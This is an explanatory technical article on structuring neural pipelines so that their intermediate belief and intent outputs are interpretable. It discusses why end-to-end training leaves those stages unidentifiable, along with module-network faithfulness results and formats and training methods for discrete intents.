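# Structuring neural pipelines so that their intermediate outputs are interpretable beliefs and intents

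## What beliefs, intents and pipelines are

A neural pipeline is a machine-learning system made of stages, each of which takes the output of earlier stages as input. Some pipelines follow the everyday explanation that people act on their beliefs and intents. One stage updates a belief about the world, the next turns that belief into an intent (the concrete goal of the moment), and the last turns the belief and intent into an action. This layout is appealing because a person could read the intermediate outputs to see what the system represents as true and what goal it is pursuing. Whether these outputs deserve the names "belief" and "intent" depends on how the designers build and train the stages.

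### Stages and how they learn

A learned stage is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A rule-based stage, such as a route-finding algorithm, has no learned parameters because a programmer writes all of it by hand. An intermediate output is what one stage passes to the next. Researchers call an intermediate output latent if it does not appear in the data. For example, a recording of someone walking through a building shows what they saw and did, but not what they believed or where they meant to go.

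The usual way to train a system with several learned stages is end-to-end training, which Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, defines as applying gradient-based learning to the system as a whole. The system produces a final output, a formula measures the error against the recorded answer, and the training procedure nudges every parameter in every stage so that the error shrinks. The gradient is what makes the nudging possible: for each parameter, it is the rate at which the error changes when that parameter moves slightly. For a parameter θ in a middle stage whose output is z, the chain rule of calculus gives

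∂error/∂θ = (∂error/∂action) × (∂action/∂z) × (∂z/∂θ).

All three factors must exist and be useful for training. Suppose the last stage is a search algorithm that returns either "turn left" or "turn right". A tiny change in z then either leaves the answer unchanged or flips it, so the middle factor is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the flip, and θ gets no usable signal. Designers of end-to-end systems therefore make every module differentiable, as Glasmachers describes. The error formula contains only the final output, so it does not directly constrain what z means.

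### Belief, desire and intent

The terms "belief" and "intent" come from the philosophy of action. Bratman (1987) developed a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans, and computer scientists adopted the resulting belief-desire-intention (BDI) model as a design for software. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain the three parts using an air traffic management system. The system's beliefs are its information about the likely state of its surroundings, such as the wind, and it revises them after each reading. They call this information belief rather than knowledge because it rests on assumptions that sometimes fail, such as the accuracy of a sensor. The system's desires are its objectives and their payoffs. It can have many objectives at once, and they can conflict, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and keeping the runway as busy as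 possible. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen.

The need for intentions is less obvious, since beliefs and desires together already determine what would be best. Rao and Georgeff argue that a controller that works out its best action afresh at every step loses time it could have used to act, and conditions such as the wind may change before it finishes. But if it never reconsiders, it will carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Storing the current choice lets a system stick to it and reconsider only when something significant changes. Philosophers make a related point about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits Bratman, among others, with stressing that intention involves commitment, which separates it from even the strongest desire.

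A desire is a lasting preference over outcomes, and an intent is what the agent is pursuing now. Someone playing a ten-minute rescue game may want as many points as possible throughout, while her intent to reach the room at the end of the corridor lasts twenty seconds. Research papers draw this distinction less clearly. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) treat a desire as a utility function, which assigns a number to how much the agent values each outcome and stays constant through an episode. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) give each simulated pedestrian stable preferences over kinds of destination, such as places to eat, and use "goal" and "intention" interchangeably for the one destination the pedestrian is walking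 to. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) have a "desire model" that would be more clearly named an "intent stage", because it outputs the position on the map that a person is heading for.

### The three maps

Oguntola and colleagues write the pipeline as three functions, or maps:

- **m(b, o)**, the belief stage, takes the current belief b and a new observation o and returns an updated belief.
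- **g(b) = z**, the intent stage, takes the updated belief and returns an intent z.
- **f(b, z) = a**, the action stage, takes the belief and the intent and returns an action a.

For example, a player with a pre-disaster floor plan is searching a damaged building for injured victims. She knows that one victim remains, in either the storeroom or the office, and thinks the two equally likely, so her belief b gives each room a probability of 0.5. She opens the storeroom and sees bare floor. This observation is o, and m moves all of the probability to the office. From this new belief, g produces the intent z, "reach the office". Her floor plan shows a doorway through the kitchen, so f returns the action "turn left". Half a second later she sees something else, and the cycle repeats from her current belief.

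The action stage needs the belief as well as the intent, because another player with the same intent who believes that rubble has blocked the kitchen would turn right and take the long way round. The intent stage receives only the belief. If a player cares more about critically injured victims than about the others, no variable in the three maps represents that preference. It can only be encoded in the parameters of g, which determine which intent follows from which belief. This may be why g is called a desire model.

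### Whose belief it is

A robot can use the same maps in two ways. It can use them to make its own decisions, by updating b, choosing z and carrying out a. Rao and Georgeff had this use in mind. It can also use them to model the human player it is watching. Then b is a guess at what she believes, z is a guess at where she is going, and a is a forecast of her next move. Oguntola and colleagues say explicitly that their model is for an observer and that they are not training an agent to do the task.

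An observer who builds such a model is attempting theory of mind, the attribution of mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Psychologists test for it in children with the Sally-Anne task. The child watches a character leave an object in one place and go away. Someone then moves the object, and the child is asked where the character thinks it is. To answer correctly, the child must represent the character's belief while knowing that it is false.

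"The belief is correct" therefore means different things in the two jobs. When the robot is deciding for itself, its belief is correct if it matches the building, but when it is modelling the player, the belief it attributes to her is correct if it matches what she believes. If rubble blocks the kitchen and she has not found out, the observer's model of her should contain "kitchen clear". An observer that recorded the blockage instead would mispredict her next turn. Doering and colleagues built their simulation around this difference between what is believed and what is true. All 24 destinations are open, but the simulated pedestrians wrongly believe that some are closed, so every "closed" that the model correctly attributes to a pedestrian is false.

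The two meanings also need different evidence. A developer can check a robot's own belief against the actual building, but checking a belief attributed to a person requires a record of what that person thought. Doering and colleagues point out that real behavioural datasets contain no labels for what people believed. They could score their model only because the simulator had assigned the beliefs.

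### Two earlier approaches

Cognitive scientists had a method for attributing mental states well before the neural pipelines, and its mental states were explicit from the start. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people interpret an action by running a planner backwards: assume that the agent acts more or less rationally, then ask which mental states would have made this action a sensible choice. In the standard example a student leaves his office for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, walks past it, looks round the corner of a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. The 16 people whom Baker and colleagues asked judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had probably expected, wrongly, to find the Mexican truck round the corner. No Mexican truck appears anywhere in the scene. The model reaches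 the same verdict through Bayes' rule, which for a single action A reads

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

S is the situation, P is what the agent perceives, B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after perceiving it (B stands for the pair), and D is the desire. From right to left, the factors represent the observer's prior assumptions, what the agent can see from where he stands, how seeing it changes his belief, and how belief and desire lead to action. The third factor corresponds to m. The last corresponds to g and f combined, but it has a variable for desire and none for intent, the reverse of the three maps.

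The strength of inverse planning is that the modeller defines B, so its meaning is clear. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, also showed that including the belief variable improves the fit to human judgements. Their full model matched those judgements substantially better than one in which the agent already knows where every truck is, or one in which his belief never changes. They acknowledge that the inference is ill-posed. If Harold walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked, he may have believed it was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed the book badly enough to try. Choosing between these explanations requires assumptions about which beliefs and desires are likely. The modeller has to supply those assumptions, along with the list of possible worlds, the rule for lines of sight, the cost of a step and the form that imperfect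 rationality takes. This is manageable for three trucks and two parking spots, but Oguntola and colleagues consider the Bayesian methods hard to scale to larger environments. Work on these methods continues, and Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, use joint inference over goals, beliefs and plans to give a meaning to sentences about what someone thinks.

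In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead had a network learn to model other agents entirely from examples. Their network, ToMnet, receives records of artificial agents moving around small grid worlds. One subnetwork condenses an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers, the character embedding. Another condenses the current episode so far into a mental-state embedding, and a third uses both to predict what the agent will do next. The researchers trained all of it end-to-end, with no hand-written planner. They then staged a Sally-Anne test in which an agent saw its favourite object and walked off to reach a subgoal, and the object was sometimes moved while out of the agent's sight. ToMnet, which had access to the whole grid, correctly predicted that the agent would head for the old location. It did much the same even when its training had included no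 such moves. ToMnet predicts behaviour well, but no number in the mental-state embedding stands for "thinks the object is on the left", and Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this ToMnet cannot report what an agent believes. To get such reports, they had to add another output and train it on belief labels, which the observed agents had learned to produce.

Doering and colleagues describe the choice between the two traditions as one between transparency and flexibility. A pipeline with named stages is meant to provide some of both. It represents belief and intent separately, as a planner does, and a network learns at least part of the connection between them.

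### Why anyone wants to read the middle

A forecast that the player will turn left is useful to a teammate, but the teammate can't tell from it whether she needs help. If the teammate knows about the rubble in the kitchen and can also read that she believes the kitchen is clear, he can warn her before she makes the trip. Oguntola and colleagues give an example from their own game, where a beep signals a victim nearby and some players don't know what it means. When such a player walks past the door, the useful intervention is to explain the beep. An explicit belief can also be changed to test what would follow. Doering and colleagues want to mark a destination as closed in an agent's belief and see where the model then predicts the agent will go.

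The other use is to repair the model. Suppose the model forecasts a left turn and the player goes right. The fault could be in m, which failed to infer that she saw the rubble; in g, which inferred the wrong destination; or in f, which computed a poor route even though the other two were correct. Each fault has a different fix, and an engineer cannot identify the fault from the wrong forecast alone.

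One could instead train an ordinary network and try to explain it afterwards. Saliency methods, the most popular of these post-hoc explanations, score how much each input mattered to an output. Oguntola and colleagues cite findings that many common ones give results that depend on neither the model nor the data. Other post-hoc methods look inside the finished network for directions that correspond to human concepts, but the network may not represent concepts that way. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, where the builders impose the structure before or during training. This gives the intermediate outputs a fixed place and a name, but it does not guarantee that they affect what the system does. For example, the agents that supplied ToMnet's belief labels had a dedicated output for where they believed each object was, but Rabinowitz and colleagues note that this output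 had no causal effect on how the agents moved.

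## Why end-to-end training does not fix what the middle stages mean

The three maps name the stages and put them in order, but end-to-end training uses only the order. Oguntola and colleagues warn that if all three stages were neural networks trained end to end, there would be "nothing that constrains the intermediate outputs" to be what their names suggest. They do not state the reasons, which follow from the maps and from older results about inferring goals from behaviour.

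### Relabelling

Suppose training has produced a perfect pipeline for the rescue game with three possible intents: 1 for the storeroom, 2 for the office and 3 for the exit. If we swap 1 and 2 in g's output and change f to match, every predicted move stays the same. But anyone who still uses the original numbering will think that a player heading for the storeroom is heading for the office, and vice versa.

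The same trick works for any invertible map φ on intents, meaning any recoding that can be undone. Replace the two stages with

g′(b) = φ(g(b)) and f′(b, z) = f(b, φ⁻¹(z)).

The new pipeline's action is then

f′(b, g′(b)) = f(b, φ⁻¹(φ(g(b)))) = f(b, g(b)).

This holds for every belief b, including those that never came up in training, so the two systems have the same error on any recording and more data cannot distinguish them. Three codes can stand for three places in 3! = 6 ways, which gives six equivalent systems. Ten places give 3,628,800. If the intent is a position on the map, φ can rotate or stretch the coordinates in infinitely many ways. The same is true of beliefs, since m can encode them in any way that g, f and m itself can undo.

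End-to-end training does not favor the intended code. If three output units of g represent the three intents, and the starting weights are drawn at random from one distribution, then the units are interchangeable at the start, and all six ways of matching intents to units are equally likely.

The argument assumes that f can learn to apply φ⁻¹ to its input, as a flexible network can. A hand-written route planner that takes map coordinates as input cannot. Using a fixed stage therefore removes much of the freedom to re-encode the intermediate outputs, though they sometimes satisfy fixed rules and still have the wrong meanings.

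Relabelling is also the milder problem, because someone who knows the true intents can work out afterwards which label stands for which intent. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) used a similar approach in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* to test whether each module in a network had specialised in one rule. They had no reason to expect a particular module to learn a particular rule, so their alignment score uses the one-to-one pairing of modules and rules that fits best. They could compute it because they had generated the data and knew which rule applied to each example, whereas recordings of human players don't come with the players' intents labelled.

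### Collapse

No key helps if the intent stage is not computing an intent at all. Since g computes z from b alone and f also receives b, z contains no information that f lacks, and a flexible f can work out the destination for itself:

f′(b, z) = f(b, g(b)), whatever z is.

Now g can always output the number 1 without changing any predicted action. It can also do f's work by planning the whole route and outputting a code for "turn left". Then f only has to copy the code, and the "intent" is really an action. The belief stage could likewise store the raw observations and leave all the inference to g and f.

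Once f ignores z, gradient training does not correct the problem, because the factor ∂action/∂z in the chain rule is zero and g receives no signal that would make its output useful again.

A related result in statistics concerns models that explain data x through a latent variable z. By Bayes' rule, p(z | x) ∝ p(x | z) × p(z), so if the data are equally probable under every value of z, the posterior p(z | x) equals the prior p(z). Statisticians call this posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves the converse, that the posterior collapses only if the likelihood p(x | z) does not depend on z.

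A collapsed pipeline can therefore fit as well as a proper one, but only experiments can show whether training produces a collapsed one. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 small models on artificial tasks in which a known rule generated each example, such as one of several ways of adding two weighted numbers. They gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules, and compared it with an ideal version that they had wired to use one module per rule. The ideal version usually performed best, so specialisation was possible and useful, but end-to-end training didn't find it. Some modules went almost unused while others covered several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. It helped only slightly to give the part of the network that chose the modules no input except which rule applied.

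The same thing can happen when the stages are language models that exchange messages in plain English. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps, with a reward only for the final answer. They hid one agent's message from the model's attention and measured how much the next message changed. Before training, both agents influenced the next message. Afterwards the reasoning agent had much less influence, and it often returned blanks or copied the plan. The system's score on MATH500, a set of maths problems, went from 75.0 to 74.4. Part of the cause was specific to this method, whose training formula favoured exchanges with fewer turns. Removing that bias reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

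In reinforcement learning, options closely resemble the intent stage. An option is a sub-policy that an agent follows for several moves, until a termination rule ends it. The option-critic method learns both the sub-policies and the termination rule from reward alone. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes two common outcomes: options shrink to a single move, or the agent uses one option for everything. It lists a general remedy as an open problem.

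More options can help an agent reach its goal faster even when the options are not useful subgoals. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested this in a small grid world of four rooms. They forced the agent to choose a new option after every move, so that no option could represent a lasting commitment. Going from one option to eight still cut the average journey from 963 steps to 122, compared with 117 when the agent learned when to end each option. A typical option had locked onto a bad move in about 60% of states, however many options there were. But the chance that every option was bad in the same state fell from 59% to 4%, so the extra options served as backups. In another version of the task, training a single option with more exploration cut the journey from 307 steps to 55.

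Some language models reason in vectors instead of words, and these intermediate outputs can contribute little too. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing the vectors has little effect on the reasoning that follows. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that in models that reason about images, the vectors grow more alike as the model produces them.

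### A goal for every behaviour

Even if the codes are known and neither stage is idle, the recorded actions may not determine the goal, because what someone does depends on both what she wants and how she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p, which includes all of the person's biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, and any pair with p(R) = π fits it perfectly.

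Take a player at a junction with a victim to the left and an empty room to the right. She always turns left. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | Predicted turn |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for the victim, 0 for the empty room | Left |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the victim, 0 for the empty room | Left |
| Turns left whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Left |

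The top row describes someone who wants to save the victim, and the middle row describes someone who wants to avoid the victim but always chooses the worst action for that goal. A teammate who wants to help her would do opposite things in each case, so the two descriptions differ in more than name. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is one line, because a planner can ignore the reward, as in the bottom row. Likewise, any intent in the pipeline is compatible with any action if f can be any function.

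Choosing the simplest explanation does not pick out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Running a planner on its reward yields the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy. The "always do exactly this, reward zero" pair adds only a few lines to the policy, so it is close to the minimum. Flipping the sign of the reward and making the planner flip it back adds almost no length, so the villain in the middle row is about as simple as the rescuer. A realistic account of a human being is much longer, because it has to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for something, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine.

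So a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers, or at best can't choose between the right one and its opposite. The results about the simple pairs hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic pair is more complex, and support this with informal arguments. Watching the player for longer would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows her whole policy. They conclude that the observer must make "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives.

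Later work on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour, mostly assumes a planner and examines how much ambiguity remains. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, and identify which ones for different sources of data. This matters because some ambiguity is harmless, as two rewards that always lead to the same actions are interchangeable for someone who only wants to act on them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to three standard planners, including the Boltzmann-rational one, which picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. They also give exact conditions for how far real behaviour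 can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward goes wrong. These conditions are especially important for human data, since no simple planner describes people correctly.

A small calculation shows where the remaining ambiguity comes from. In a common model of noisy choice, described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026),

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

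where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the long-run value that the agent expects from it. If the player turns left 73% of the time and right 27%, the left turn is worth about 1 more to her. The values could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. Since Q also mixes together immediate rewards, expected later rewards and beliefs about what each action leads to, many combinations give the same difference.

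*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an observer can recover the reward of noisy agents of this kind, up to an added constant, by watching them pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. The discount factor sets the proportion by which each extra step of delay shrinks a reward. The standard assumption is that this proportion stays the same at every step, but people often don't behave that way. For agents that discount differently, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that behaviour generally reveals too little of the reward to identify even the best policy.

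Beliefs are easier to infer when the goal is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win. With the reward fixed, researchers could estimate how servers believe the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. For a pipeline, this suggests holding some stages fixed and learning the rest. End-to-end training instead leaves the belief, the goal and the planner all free.

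### Neural module networks, measured in 2020

A neural module network answers a question by turning it into a small program and running one learned module for each step. For the statement "All the dogs are black", the program finds all the dogs in an image, selects the black ones, counts each set and checks that the counts match. For years researchers presented such programs as explanations of the answers, usually after looking at a few examples. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) measured whether each module performed the operation it was named for.

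Their visual test used NLVR2, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a sentence about two images is true. An object detector first proposes boxes around objects, and each "find" or "filter" module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct programs, so only the modules could be at fault, and trained the network on the true-or-false answers. Experts then drew the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples. A module's output was the set of boxes to which it gave a probability above 0.5, and a box counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with one the experts had drawn. The faithfulness score is F1, which combines the share of the module's boxes that are correct with the share of the experts' boxes that it finds. A perfect network would score only 0.89, because the detector misses some objects.

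The basic network reached 71.2% accuracy and a faithfulness score of 0.11. An ordinary network without modules reached 71.7% on the same data, so accuracy did not reveal that the named steps were almost all wrong. This is an example of collapse: if "find dogs" returns only the black dogs, "filter black" has nothing left to do, and the count of black dogs is still correct.

Much of the fault lay in the counting module, which sits near the end of the program. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs:

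- **Layer-count** runs the visual features of the boxes through several neural layers. It can recognise dogs and colours itself, so the earlier modules get little useful feedback.
- **Sum-count** has no parameters and just adds up the probabilities. An error in the count therefore points straight back at the boxes that caused it. But it counts overlapping boxes twice, and twenty boxes at 5% each add up to one object.
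- **Graph-count** cannot see the visual features either, but it uses fewer than 300 parameters to learn to discount overlapping and doubtful boxes.

They then made two more fixes. First, they decontextualised the input by hiding every word that a module was not supposed to use before computing the vector. This was needed because modern language networks represent each word in a way that depends on its neighbours. The vector for "car" in "red car" therefore contains some information about "red", and "find car" can learn to find only red cars. Second, they pretrained "find" and "filter" on GQA, another dataset, where labels show which boxes are correct.

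| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised and pretrained | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The full set of repairs lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and the score was still only about half of the ceiling. Scores also varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins.

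A second experiment used DROP, a set of questions about written passages that require steps such as counting or comparing numbers. Here the modules select words in the passage, and the score is lower when they give more probability to the correct words. Without supervision of the modules, the score was 11.2. Training the modules that find numbers and dates on automatically generated labels lowered it to 6.5, and modules without such labels also improved. Answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7, so making the modules more faithful does not always reduce performance.

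The choice of modules also affected faithfulness. Without modules for sorting and comparing, the faithfulness score was 8.4 (lower is better), because the "find touchdowns" module then had to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. In a version trained without example programs, Subramanian and colleagues removed a module that could read the answer straight from the passage. This improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8.

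Faithful modules do not always cope better with new combinations of steps. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. On DROP, however, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when networks trained on "maximum" and "greater than" questions were tested on "minimum" and "less than" questions. Evidence from other module networks is equally mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) reviews a test on new kinds of question about simple 3D scenes, where one design failed even with the correct programs and another, which passed smaller outputs between modules, was nearly perfect. The designs differed in several other ways, so the size of the outputs may not be the reason.

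### Newer measurements

The networks of 2020 were small by current standards, but the repairs are still in use. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) feeds each module the correct output of the previous one early in training, gradually switches to the modules' own outputs, and adds a penalty for wrong intermediate answers. But for some modules, no correct outputs can be extracted from the data.

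Much larger models show a similar gap between the step they state and the step that determines the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open language models by having them write an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist, before giving a final answer. In each task a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure, so the researchers could edit the structure and know how the answer should change. On three of the four datasets, the share of cases in which the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit was 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which it matched before the edit.

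The model still has access to the original problem when it answers, just as f still has access to b, and it can bypass the structure. This was clearest in the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters. Its predictions of a short program's output matched its own written trace 74% of the time, but they matched both before and after an edit to the trace only 16% of the time. When Somov and colleagues made the models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, most of the gap disappeared. Nobody had trained these models end-to-end as pipelines, and the researchers had switched off the reasoning mode in those that had one, so the figures reflect the layout more than the training.

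### Could the structure emerge anyway?

These arguments show only that training can produce meaningless stages, and useful structure sometimes appears unaided. Mittal and colleagues found more specialisation in trained networks than in ones that chose modules at random. Berlot-Attwell describes a module network that marks objects in images. Its intermediate outputs mostly matched their names, although one module ended up preparing the input for others instead of performing its own task.

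The best recent evidence for the optimistic view comes from *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026), which looked for separate functions inside networks that nobody had divided into parts. It used a test called double dissociation, in which removing one part of the network's activity should damage one function and spare another, and removing a second part should do the opposite. In a type of recurrent network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, the functions for two unrelated tasks were separate, but each was spread across the same neurons. Groups of single neurons therefore scored 0.00 on the test, while the score was 0.37 after a rotation of the activity and 0.47 after a more general linear map.

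This is the relabelling problem again, with φ as a rotation, and undoing it requires outside information. Saha and colleagues used the correct answers for each task to find the right map. In language models, they used pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different grammar, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. To do the same in the rescue game, a researcher would need pairs of moments when the player had the same intent but different beliefs, and choosing them would require knowing her beliefs and intents. Researchers who decode beliefs from a network's activations need similar labels. The recurrent networks also had an advantage over a belief-intent pipeline, because the training data included separate correct answers for each of the 11 tasks, so the error formula already distinguished the tasks.

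## Choosing the form that beliefs and intents take

A designer can narrow down what an intermediate output means by limiting the values it can take. Oguntola and colleagues list this and writing some stages by hand as the two simplest ways to add structure to a pipeline. For example, the designer can require the intent stage to return one position on the map instead of any list of numbers.

### Four formats

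| Format | What it can express | What it leaves out | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief as a probability for each block type in each cell of a map | How sure the player is that a cell contains a wall, a door or a victim | Links between cells, and facts that aren't about what is where | Whether the map fits what the player has seen |
| Belief as a yes or no for each of 24 places | Which places the pedestrian thinks are open | Reasons, and any doubts the pedestrian has | Each entry, if a record of the belief exists |
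| Intent as one location | Where the person is heading | Why they are going there | Where they go next |
| Intent as one category, such as "get food" | The purpose of the trip | Which place they will choose | What kind of place they reach, if each place serves one purpose |

Oguntola and colleagues use the first format. Their grid treats victims as a type of block and stores a separate set of probabilities for each cell, so it loses information about how the cells depend on each other. In the earlier example, the player knows that one victim remains, in either the storeroom or the office. The grid can give both locations a probability of 0.5, but the same numbers would also describe a player who thinks there may be two victims or none. If she finds the storeroom empty, the grid doesn't imply that the victim is in the office. Representing "exactly one of these two" would require a probability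 for each possible arrangement of the building. A map of 10 by 10 cells with five block types has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ arrangements, whereas the grid needs only 500 numbers.

The grid records facts about individual cells, so it also has no place for general knowledge, such as what the beeps mean or that critically injured victims are worth 30 points and the others 10. This knowledge affects where a player goes, so Oguntola and colleagues use separate labelled concepts to record which of these facts the player knows.

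The yes/no format comes from Doering and colleagues. Each simulated pedestrian definitely believes that a place is open or definitely believes that it is closed, and the model outputs the probability that the belief is "open". A probability of 0.5 represents uncertainty about what the pedestrian believes, whereas in the grid it means that the player is unsure. A pedestrian in the main simulation believes that at most five of the 24 places are closed, so a model that always predicts "open" gets at least 79% of the entries right. Anyone checking this output should therefore look at the closed entries in particular.

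An intent expressed as a location is the easiest of the four to check, because a recording shows where the person went, although someone who changes her mind never reaches the place she was heading for. The format also leaves out the purpose of the trip. If one player approaches a door to search the room behind it and another approaches it to escape a fire, both have the same intent in this format.

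A category can separate these two cases, and it stays the same when some beliefs change. For example, a person who learns that one café is closed still intends to get food. But a route planner needs a specific destination, so the simulator of Doering and colleagues uses both. For each trip, it draws one of six categories, then picks one of the four places in that category, skipping any that the pedestrian believes are closed.

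### Training a network to choose from a list

An intent stage that returns only its highest-scoring option blocks the gradient, just as a search algorithm does. For example, a stage that scores the storeroom 2, the office 1 and the exit 0 would return only the storeroom. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to avoid blocking the gradient.

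- **Softmax** exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum: (2, 1, 0) → (0.67, 0.24, 0.09).
- **Gumbel-softmax** adds random noise, here (0.1, 1.6, −0.3), divides by a "temperature", here 0.5, and then applies softmax: (2.1, 2.6, −0.3) / 0.5 → (0.27, 0.73, 0.00).
- **Straight-through estimation** passes on the top choice, (2, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 0), but applies the gradient for that output directly to the scores: (2, 1, 0) − (0.3, −0.5, 0) = (1.7, 1.5, 0).

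Softmax gives a usable gradient because every score affects every probability, but it passes the action stage a mixture instead of a choice. If the intent is a position, the weighted average of the storeroom and the office may lie inside the wall between them. Softmax also never gives an option a probability of exactly zero. A variant called sparsemax can do so. It turns the scores (2, 1, 0) into the probabilities (1, 0, 0), and (1.5, 1, 0) into (0.75, 0.25, 0).

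Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores so that the stage tries different options during training. The noise is distributed so that each option's chance of getting the highest noisy score equals its softmax probability, which is about 24% for the office. Lowering the temperature brings the output closer to a single choice, but makes the gradient tiny almost everywhere and very large near the point where the choice switches.

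With straight-through estimation, the action stage always receives a discrete choice. The gradient is wrong, since the true one is zero, but it often points in a useful direction. In the example, a second identical step would raise the office's score above the storeroom's.

All three methods still need a gradient from the action stage, so they cannot train the intent stage through a route-finding algorithm. If the list is short, the designer can instead run the action stage once for every intent and average the errors. Suppose that only "office" leads to the recorded action, so the errors are 1, 0 and 1. The average is

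0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.76,

and training can lower it by making "office" more probable. No derivative of the action stage is needed, because the gradient passes only through the probabilities. The choice of format determines whether this is affordable. An intent with 24 options takes 24 runs, but a belief with 24 yes/no entries has 2²⁴ possible values, or about 16.8 million.

The training method can also affect what the output means. Niculae and colleagues describe an experiment by Mihaylova and others on one task where the correct intermediate value was known. Methods like softmax and methods like straight-through estimation reached similar final accuracy. The softmax-like methods learned faster and depended less on the starting weights, but were worse at recovering the intended intermediate value. This ranking may not hold on other tasks.

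### Rules that connect outputs

A format limits each output separately, but some outputs are impossible only in combination. For example, a player would not intend to walk to a cell that she believes is a wall. A rule that excludes this combination has to refer to her belief rather than the real building, since she may be heading for a doorway without knowing that rubble has blocked it.

Oguntola and colleagues build a version of this rule into their training examples by sampling intents only at cells that hold a victim or a door according to the belief state. This teaches the network a pattern but does not force it to follow the pattern later. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) surveys more direct methods. Most of them apply rules to a network's final outputs, but some can also apply rules to named units inside the network or to the intermediate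 stages of a pipeline.

One method adds a penalty to the error formula. The semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, is

L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} Π_{i: xᵢ = 1} pᵢ Π_{i: xᵢ = 0} (1 − pᵢ).

Here α is the rule, pᵢ is the network's probability that output i is "yes", and x is a list of yes/no values. The sum over every list that satisfies the rule is the probability of satisfying the rule if we draw each value independently. Training minimises the existing error plus w times this penalty, where w sets how much the rule counts.

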